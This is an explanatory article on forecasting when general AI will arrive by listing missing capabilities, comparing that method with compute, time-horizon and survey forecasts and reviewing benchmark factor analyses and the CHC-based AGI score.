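# Forecasting general AI by counting the missing components

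## What is a forecast made by counting missing components?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does one kind of work. A chess program, for example, can beat the world champion but be unable to read a bus timetable. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fall between the two. They learn from large amounts of text and can write software and solve mathematics problems. But a model that outdoes most adults at one task may fail at another that most adults find easy.

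Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Writers have since applied the term to many kinds of capable system, which complicates predictions of when AGI will arrive.

A component-counting forecast is a prediction of when general AI will arrive, based on the abilities AI still lacks. The forecaster lists those abilities, estimates how long each will take to build, and combines the estimates into a date. A component is one ability that a general system needs, such as visual reasoning or long-term memory. A gap is the distance between what AI can do now and what a component requires.

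The blogger shash42 (2025) argues briefly for this method in *An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI*, calling it a countdown of capabilities. In this view, researchers overcome one obstacle at a time and test scores jump, so forecasters can't simply extend a smooth curve. Because the size of a jump is little help in predicting when researchers will overcome the next obstacle, it is more useful to know which obstacles remain. But shash42 concedes that it is hard to predict when researchers will find out how to teach a model a given ability, and offers no date, so a forecaster with a good list can still be guessing about the timing.

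### The five steps

Forecasters differ in how much arithmetic they do, but the work comes down to this:

1. Define the target: what a system must be able to do to count as AGI.
2. List the components that the target needs.
3. Judge how far each component has come. The usual evidence is a benchmark, a set of test problems with a score, which allows comparison between AI systems and, if people have taken the same test, between AI and people.
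4. Estimate the time that each component still needs.
5. Combine the estimates into one date, with an allowance for whatever the list omits.

Since nobody knows these times exactly, a careful forecaster gives a spread. The median is the date the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. An 80% interval is a range the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true date, usually with a 10% chance that the date falls before the range and a 10% chance that it falls after.

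Khoja and Hiscott (2025) make such a forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Their target is a publicly released model with an AGI score above 95%. The score, defined by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) in *A Definition of AGI*, is an average across ten cognitive domains. Khoja and Hiscott then assess each gap separately. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and its GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott therefore expect ordinary engineering to close the gap in visual reasoning. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training and retain the results, looks harder. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, and they think the field needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

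Khoja estimates a 50% chance of reaching the target by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The article contains no formula for deriving those years from the gaps, so the fifth step is Khoja's own judgement. The article also includes no separate allowance for abilities that the ten domains leave out.

### A worked example

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do the whole job of a good research assistant who works at a computer. The forecaster decides that three components are missing.

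| Missing component | Where it stands | Median time still needed | 80% interval | Chance of completion by the start of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | Systems score 76 where people score 90, and gain 7 points a year | 2 years | 1 to 4 years | 98% |
| Running a month-long project | Systems succeed 40% of the time, must reach 80%, and gain 10 points a year | 4 years | 2 to 8 years | 77% |
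| Continual learning | No working method | 6 years | 2 to 18 years | 50% |

The tempting answer is 2033, since separate teams can work on all three at once and the slowest component has a median of six years. But the assistant needs every one of them. If delays in one component have nothing to do with delays in the others, the chance that all three exist by the start of 2033 is 0.98 × 0.77 × 0.50, or about 38%. The chance reaches 50% only in early 2034, and the 80% interval runs from the second half of 2030 to early 2045. (These figures treat each estimate as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so the late side of each interval is longer than the early side.)

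The forecaster suspects that the list is incomplete, and so assigns a 50% chance that there is a fourth component as hard as continual learning. This moves the median to mid-2035 and the 80% interval to 2031–2048.

Every part of that result could be wrong, even though it looks respectable. First, the target could mislead. An assistant that cannot open a drawer is useful to a software company but of little use in a chemistry laboratory, so two readers could take "2035" to mean different events.

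The list might divide the job badly. Careful people disagree about how to divide it. Burnell and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues each list ten components of general intelligence, but the two sets differ. Burnell and colleagues make social cognition a separate component, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over knowledge, vision and reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues also count speed as one of their ten, while Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately from theirs.

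The score of 76 might overstate what the systems can do. Developers sometimes train a model on questions close to those in the test, and one ability can mask the lack of another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of models that lack long-term memory but appear to have it because they hold a huge amount of text in working memory. This workaround fails on jobs that take days or weeks.

The two time estimates based on trends could be wrong if those trends change. The six-year estimate for continual learning is not based on a trend and has the least evidence behind it, but it affects the final date most. Halving it moves the combined median (before the allowance) by almost two years, while halving the estimate for visual reasoning moves it by less than a month.

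The multiplication also has a weakness because it assumes that the delays are unrelated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the same problem in a model of whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. The model has four ingredients: hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience. In the model, emulation arrives when the last ingredient does, with a median date of 2064. The model treats the ingredients as independent, but better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. The order of work matters too. If engineers had to finish each component before starting the next, the three medians in the invented example would add up to twelve years, giving a date of 2039. The calculation also leaves out the time needed for integration, the work of making three separately built abilities function as one system.

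Finally, the even odds on a fourth component had no basis. A forecaster could defend one in ten or nine in ten about as well.

### Three other ways to reach a date

Other forecasters don't list missing components. Some extrapolate computing power, or compute, which is the amount of calculation developers can afford for training a system. Compute is an input to AI and is fairly easy to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute behind leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The best-known forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model of 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation nature needed to produce general intelligence, using yardsticks that range from one human lifetime of brain activity to the whole of evolution. She then projected when a developer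 could afford that much, accounting for more efficient algorithms, cheaper hardware and greater willingness to spend. Epoch AI gives the model's median date as 2052.

The yardsticks range from about 10^24 to 10^52 operations, and no trend in chip prices can narrow that range. Sarma and colleagues also object that nobody has demonstrated the assumed link between a brain's worth of computing and general intelligence. If continual learning needs an idea that no one has had yet, a compute forecast has no variable for the resulting delay.

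Another approach extrapolates a single measure of performance. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's updated figures, puts the newer pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It says this pace suggests a median of about three years to AGI, though it expects the pace to drop back in 2026 or 2027. The evidence is weaker for long tasks, because only five of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have a measured human time, and the rest have estimates.

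Forecasting a date from a curve also requires a threshold for what counts as AGI. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, offers a scale of thresholds. A "t-AGI" is a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each. A one-minute AGI answers questions about a short text better than most experts do, a one-day AGI develops new apps, and a one-year AGI beats people at basically everything. AGI is then a matter of degree, so the forecaster must first choose a value of t. Someone who counts components will also worry that an overall measure can rise while one necessary ability does not improve. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this worry about their own scale, on which a system could score 90% overall but zero on storing new memories, and would then work like a person with amnesia.

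The last method is to ask experts for a date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a newer panel, in which the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 2047. The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely.

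Surveys draw on knowledge that no formula contains, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and others for the chance by a given year. The first wording put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Readers also can't see which missing abilities the respondents had in mind. A component count is better in this one respect, even if its numbers are poor, because when somebody solves continual learning, one row of the table changes and anyone can redo the calculation.

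### The date depends on the target

Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from different definitions of it. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They exclude physical skills and distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people. The expert panel's target was between those two: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI 2027 forecast of April 2025 counted the gaps to a narrower target than any of these, an AI that does all of a company's coding better than its best engineers.

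In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the 2047 figure was for every *task*. When other questions asked about every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues found this surprising, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and they suspect that the phrasing explains at least part of the gap. The 69 years are therefore not a clean measure of how much harder the second target is, but they do show that a date means little without a definition of the target.

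Cost also affects the date. *When We Forecast AGI*, a 2023 essay, estimates that the price of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a human-level system that costs $1,000 an hour in the laboratory would take six more years to reach $1 an hour. Actual use may come later still. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it affects society. They note that American factories took two to four decades to get the full productivity gains of electric power, but that software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

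The list of components depends on the target. Changing the target from an educated adult's abilities to Replacement AI adds rows for robot hands, cheap operation and mass production. An extra necessary component can never bring the forecast date forward, and it will usually push it back. Two forecasters with different targets could therefore agree about every gap in the invented table and still publish dates decades apart.

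Published forecasts of this kind range from Khoja's median of the end of 2028 to a median after the year 3000, which Epoch AI reports for a model that counts the remaining insights. The economist Robin Hanson's informal survey of AI specialists implies an intermediate figure of two to four centuries.

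## Is general intelligence made of parts that can be listed?

Hanson's estimate of centuries fits his view that a system able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy would have to resemble the economy, with many tools and much specialised knowledge that people built up bit by bit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that a few fairly simple general algorithms account for most of general intelligence. If Hanson is right, a list of ten components is too short, because each item stands for many parts that nobody has built yet. The list may be too long if Yudkowsky is right, since several of the ten could be the same thing under different names, and one discovery could supply them all.

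### Many tools or a few algorithms

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI system improving so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world combined. Whether that could happen depends partly on how much has to go into such a system, and anyone forecasting general AI by counting missing components needs to know the same thing.

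Hanson reasons from how innovation usually works. One good idea from a small team can transform a single product, such as a washing machine. A nation's output grows more steadily because it is the sum of thousands of products, and no single idea improves them all. Hanson thinks AGI is more like a nation's output, since it would need competence across almost the whole range of economically important mental tasks. He sees the same pattern in software, where large teams write the broadly capable programs, such as operating systems, and most of the value comes from many small improvements.

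Yudkowsky thinks people are far more capable than chimpanzees because the human brain has a better architecture, or basic design. Hanson replied that this was a one-time gain that allowed people to accumulate knowledge as a culture. Yudkowsky accepts that general intelligence may have parts, but he denies that anyone could create it by combining narrow AIs, one for each domain. If a general mind does have modules, he expects them to work much better inside one brain than spread across many companies' products.

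In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its predecessor had learned from expert games and used two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, started with no human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, a post by Yudkowsky, counts this as evidence for his side of the debate. He argued that centuries of accumulated Go knowledge were supposed to be the kind of content that slows a newcomer down, yet DeepMind got a stronger player after discarding all of it. DeepMind also hadn't needed to assemble components from a market of specialist suppliers. Yudkowsky also stressed that Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to being far better than them in about two years. He granted that Go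 is a closed world where a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was obviously not a general AI.

Hanson wasn't persuaded. He replied that computer science already had plenty of simple general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. In his view AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, and he had never claimed that the collection was complete. He argued that programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, so managing the complexity becomes the main difficulty. He wanted evidence about how complex the most broadly capable systems are, including the brain. He later added that a single large advance should shift an estimate about AI progress no more than a single large earthquake shifts an estimate about earthquakes, though two in a row would count for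 more.

The Go result was weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view than he made it sound, because a game with fixed rules is close to the best case for a simple algorithm. But calling it "one more tool" is too dismissive, because the new tool had replaced a complicated combination of older ones, an outcome that Hanson's view makes unlikely.

One reader of the exchange offered a compromise that suits component counts fairly well, comparing general intelligence to a toolbox. A toolbox holds tools such as a saw and a drill, which each help with many jobs, rather than a separate tool for building each kind of furniture. The list of tools can therefore be short even if the list of jobs is endless. The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues have this form, since memory and reasoning are tools rather than occupations.

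The debate treated algorithms and content as one question, but the evidence from language models since then differs for each. Yudkowsky has the better record on algorithms. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* recalls that in the early years of large language models, training on barely filtered web text to predict the next word produced systems that overtook specialised programs at one language task after another. Hanson has a stronger case on content than AlphaGo Zero suggested, because language models learn from as much accumulated human knowledge as their developers can collect, and those developers now invest heavily in specialised training data for particular industries. The algorithms may be simple while the content takes a long time and a lot of money to supply. In that case, many of the items in a list of missing components are really missing data.

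### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to lists of skills altogether. He argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills. His definition has four terms: the scope of tasks, the priors (what the designers built in), the experience (how much practice the system had), and the generalisation difficulty (how far the new tasks differ from the practice). If two programs play a game equally well, but one needed a hundred games to learn it and the other needed a hundred million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

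A developer with unlimited training data can therefore train a system to any level of skill, which hides how well the system generalises. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, accordingly defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. A forecaster who accepted this definition would have only one row in the table, learning efficiency. The forecaster would learn very little from ticking off coding, mathematics and medicine, because each skill could have come from more training data.

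*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, warns that Chollet's approach ties general intelligence so tightly to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark may measure aptitude for those puzzles. In practice, an employer who wants accounts prepared also doesn't much care whether the system learned accounting from ten examples or ten million. The panel target described earlier asks for professional-level work in every mainly non-physical occupation. Skills gained through massive training would count in full towards it, provided that someone could pay for all the training and that the jobs stopped changing. Chollet's objection is strongest on the second condition, because workplaces keep producing tasks that nobody prepared for. This is one reason that continual learning appears on component lists.

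In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls it a fallacy to assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 in turn as first steps towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In Mitchell's account, the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

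Intelligence may still have parts, but this argument means that a system may improve on a benchmark without getting closer to general intelligence. Counting missing components depends on treating benchmark progress as progress toward general intelligence. The argument is plainly right about Deep Blue, because improving its chess didn't make it better at anything else. Whether it applies to language models depends on whether improvement at one task goes with improvement at others, which researchers have measured.

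### Scores on different tests rise together

Language models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings for every pair among 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order and 0 means that one order is no help in guessing the other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is thus nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as another coding test would be. Epoch AI relies on this agreement when it combines 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

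The benchmarks agree partly because newer models do better on almost any test. Two benchmarks that each include models from both 2019 and 2025 will agree for that reason alone. Some pairs of benchmarks also have as few as five models in common.

Other researchers have asked how much of the difference between models a single number can account for. They usually use factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation. Psychologists have analyzed human test scores this way since Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence, *g*, in 1904. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) says that a single factor usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human scores. Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac (2024), and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*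 (2026) all report much higher figures for language models.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation that one factor captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the methods differ, but the choice of tests probably explains some of the spread. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, coding and two levels of mathematics. A single factor captures less of the variation in scores in Epoch AI's collection, which also includes video questions, operating a computer and building factories in a video game.

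Krakauer's second figure adjusts for release date, which alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation on each benchmark. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and used only each model's distance above or below that line. All ten correlations stayed positive, so models that score well for their release date in one subject tend to do so in the others. Even with only 19 models, this result is harder to dismiss than the raw correlation.

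Two of Krakauer's other results are weaker. The general factor's share of the variation seems to fall from 92% to 64% once reasoning models arrive, but the later figure rests on four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to settle the question. After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer also finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialisation. Subtraction alone would produce much of this negative correlation. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the general factor, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities under that constraint have an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. It is more interesting that, among the leftover scores, competition mathematics correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic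 with coding.

In the largest of these studies, *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, including one with a single ability behind everything and one with six unrelated abilities. They settled on an intermediate structure, in which each model has a general ability plus a specific one for each benchmark. The general ability rose steadily with model size. Specific knowledge also rose with size, but the abilities specific to two hard reasoning benchmarks hardly did. Instruction-following depended mostly on how developers had tuned the model, and some of the tuning that improved it was associated with lower scores on the ability specific to MuSR, a test of looser, story-based reasoning.

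That last result counts against the hope that every ability will improve at once. The general factor also does little to explain which models rank highest. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general ability alone, only one of those in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there. Forecasters mostly look at the best models, whose high scores depend most on things other than general ability. The sample also contains many modified copies of a few base models, though the later analyses adjust for this.

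### What makes them rise together

Test scores can share a common factor without having a common cause, as Godfrey Thomson pointed out about human intelligence in 1916. If a mind had hundreds of small, unrelated processes and each test used a random handful of them, any two tests would share a few, so their scores would correlate. A general factor would appear even though the mind had no general ability.

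Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work. Developers fund work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. AlphaGo seemed to fit the contingent world, and early language models the deep one.

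Epoch AI's evidence for the contingent world is a small second factor in its data. Models that score high on this factor are good at agentic tasks, in which they work through many steps with tools, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The factor is called "Claudiness" because the top five models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and made no similar effort in mathematics, so its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI admits that this evidence is slight, because the second factor is only borderline statistically significant.

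A better test would take an unusual ability that no developer had trained for and check whether it improved along with the others. Epoch AI suggests this but notes that it is hard to do because outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on. Until someone manages it, the safest reading is that some abilities improve with general progress and others need their own training. Developers' spending on specialised data suggests that they don't expect general progress to improve everything.

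Factor analysis works on differences between models, so all of these studies also miss any ability that every model has or every model lacks. For a component count, this matters more than anything in the table. The ADeLe Team, the researchers behind a rival method, use this limitation to explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study that covered 29 models and found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Soon afterwards, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in a larger group of models. Both the models and the tests had changed between the two studies.

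GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on continual learning, so no correlation study of those models could have detected it. The finding that "one factor captures most of the variation" therefore applies to abilities that current models have in different amounts, and not to abilities that nobody has built.

### Predicting success from a profile of abilities

The ADeLe method starts with a list of abilities chosen in advance, then tests whether the list is useful for prediction. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in 2026, defines 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as a question's length. GPT-4o graded 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on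 how much of each ability they demand, from 0 to 5 or more. Its grades agreed well with the consensus of a small human panel, with an average correlation of 0.86.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the question needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. Its strength on the third scale doesn't compensate. This applies the logic of a component count to one question at a time, and the resulting predictions can be checked.

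Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 language models. For each model, they trained a simple predictor to estimate whether the model would answer a question correctly, using only the question's demand grades and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. On the scale used to score these predictors, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of successes from failures. The predictors averaged 0.84 on tasks like those in their training data, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks left out of training. A fine-tuned language model given the full text of each question did as well on familiar tasks (0.84) but worse on unfamiliar benchmarks (0.69).

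So a list of abilities carries information that still applies to new material, which an average benchmark score does not. But for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, the largest fall among the 15 models. This is a problem for forecasters because the strongest models matter most to them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that the benchmarks cover. They tested the models on text alone, and the scales leave out vision, robotics and most of navigation.

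This probably doesn't mean that there are 18 parts. Zhou and colleagues found that six well-chosen scales predicted about as well as the full set. The list isn't unique either. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, also use 18 capabilities, but a different 18, even though several of the same researchers worked on both papers. The earlier paper leaves out working memory as not very informative about AI, while the later one includes it. The ADeLe Team say the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as somebody tests how well it predicts. If several different lists describe the same models about equally well, the number of abilities on a list depends on how researchers choose to describe the models, and a forecaster can't use that number alone to estimate how much work is left.

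How the abilities improved is more informative than how many there are. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning, learning and abstraction, and the modelling of other minds all improved in models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. (The result for other minds rests on only about 300 questions.) A forecaster who listed these four abilities as separate gaps in early 2024, each with its own estimate, would have been counting what turned out to be largely one research project, since a single change in training improved all four within a year.

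Prunty and colleagues found a similar pattern across companies. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which capabilities their work required. Performance varied more between capabilities than between model families. Each profile was jagged, with clear strengths and weaknesses, but these were much the same in rival developers' models. This is consistent with developers using a common method that has common weaknesses, and it counts against the hope that one company has already solved a problem that is holding another back. According to the employees, most kinds of work also drew on a shared core of capabilities.

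The workplace scores are not enough for a forecast. Employees rated how important each capability was, and the suitability score combines those ratings with the AI system's levels, but it doesn't show whether those levels are high enough for the work. Prunty and colleagues use a high jumper to explain why levels matter. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is far more useful than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of all attempts. To predict when a component will be finished, a forecaster also needs to know what level the work requires, and nobody has yet measured that across a whole occupation.

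Ordinary labels also don't specify how difficult the tasks are. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article on the same research, reports that one model can score above 90% on an easy "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a hard one. A forecaster could therefore judge "reasoning" nearly finished or barely started, depending on which test they chose.

### Grouping the rows

All this favours a list with fewer rows, grouped by what improves the abilities. One row would cover abilities that improve with model size, and another those that improve with training in step-by-step reasoning. Abilities that respond only to targeted data, as instruction-following and perhaps agentic work do, can keep their own rows, though they share funding, so a shortage of money would delay them all. Anything on which every model still scores near zero needs a separate row and a separate argument, because the correlation studies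 cannot show whether it will improve along with the others.

In the example of the invented research assistant, the three components had a 38% chance of all being ready by the start of 2033 if their delays were unrelated. If their delays are perfectly linked, so that all three are fast or slow together, the chance rises to 50%, the same as for the slowest component alone. The median date becomes about a year earlier, moving from early 2034 to the start of 2033. Linking the delays doesn't help much because continual learning, the slowest component, still takes six years.

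The estimate changes much more if continual learning doesn't belong in a separate row. If it improved along with everything else, as social reasoning apparently did, the slowest remaining component would be the month-long project, and the linked estimate would fall to the start of 2031. But if Hanson is right that "continual learning" covers dozens of problems, even six years is too short.

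## Which components are said to be missing, and how is the shortfall measured?

The invented research assistant lacked three components, but Hendrycks and colleagues check for dozens. They split each of the ten domains in their AGI score into narrower abilities and test those. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The individual scores that make up these totals show where each model fell short.

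### The theory behind the ten domains

The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it using factor analysis, grouping tests on which the same people did well. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes its three levels: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a pattern, at the bottom.

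Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about something new, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill that people build up by learning. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that fluid ability peaks in early adulthood and then declines, while knowledge often holds steady or grows into old age. This difference suggests that they are separate abilities.

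Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and the designers of nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow it. Some psychologists criticize it. Kevin McGrew, who did much of the recent work on the theory, co-wrote the AGI paper.

Using an established theory stops anyone from choosing domains to suit a favourite AI system. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the theory doesn't settle how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the domains, what counts as a fair test of memory, or how to average the results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) derives five domains from the same theory and gives half the total weight to sensing and movement. On that scale, a program with no body would get 50% even with perfect marks in the other four domains. Jolakoski and colleagues need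 something simpler for their equations, so they reduce the ten domains to Cattell's two.

### How a model earns its points

Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict other abilities well, which might justify giving reasoning more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues use equal weights because they don't know whether the same is true of AI.

| Domain | Examples of what a model must do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
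|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top mark in American Advanced Placement exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Score at least 4 out of 6 on graduate admissions essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Match the top 10% of people on pattern puzzles | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film up to three hours long | 2 | 4 |
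| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotate shapes mentally; generate a short video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech as well as a person | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React, search and compare as fast as an educated adult | 3 | 3 |
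| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The scoring is coarse, so models can improve at a component for years without raising the AGI score, then gain all its points at once. A model must exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks to get either of the two points for visual reasoning. GPT-5's result on one of these, SPACE, was much improved but still below 80%, so it got neither point. Another four points depend on how often a model hallucinates, or states invented facts. It must do so on fewer than 5% of questions in SimpleQA, a quiz of obscure facts. Khoja and Hiscott put GPT-5's rate at over 30%, but even a rate of 6% would have earned no points.

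GPT-5 missed 43 points, most of them because of a few problems. It lost about eighteen on handling images and sound: six in visual processing, four in auditory processing, six in working memory, and probably two on pattern puzzles shown as images. It lost another seven on speed, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute largely to its slow handling of images and sound. Long-term memory storage accounts for ten more and hallucination for four, which leaves four for everything else. A forecaster who gave each of the ten domains its own row would be splitting one problem, difficulty with images and sound, over at least four rows.

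### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, is 0% because one score is zero.

Fourati objects that the ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Abilities depend on one another (reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs lasting memory), so Fourati thinks a general system must be adequate in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues share this worry and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

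The geometric mean has the opposite fault. A system with one empty domain stays at zero however much the other nine improve. Fourati's compromise uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. If the ten scores are s₁ to s₁₀, each between 0 and 1, then

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the weakest scores. Fourati calculates M(p) across the whole range from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58%, one point above the published total.)

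Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although one of the model's scores is zero, which would normally make the geometric mean zero. The result is higher because Fourati replaces every zero with one-millionth, so that the formula still works when *p* is negative. Applying the method to the ten scores in the table gives GPT-5 about 23% with this floor, but about 36% with a floor of one-hundredth. No test could distinguish an ability of one-millionth from an ability of one-hundredth, so the exact figure of 24% doesn't deserve much weight.

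Fourati also notes that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Versions of the model scored 10% and 18%. This is weak support for the 24% figure because the puzzles don't test long-term memory, the domain that lowers that figure most.

The objection is sound, and it matters for forecasting because the choice of average changes how fast progress appears. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that improves only in long-term memory storage, from 0 to 30%. Its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while Fourati's measure would rise from 23% to about 54%. Both increases would come from the same engineering work, so neither percentage is a guide to how much work remains.

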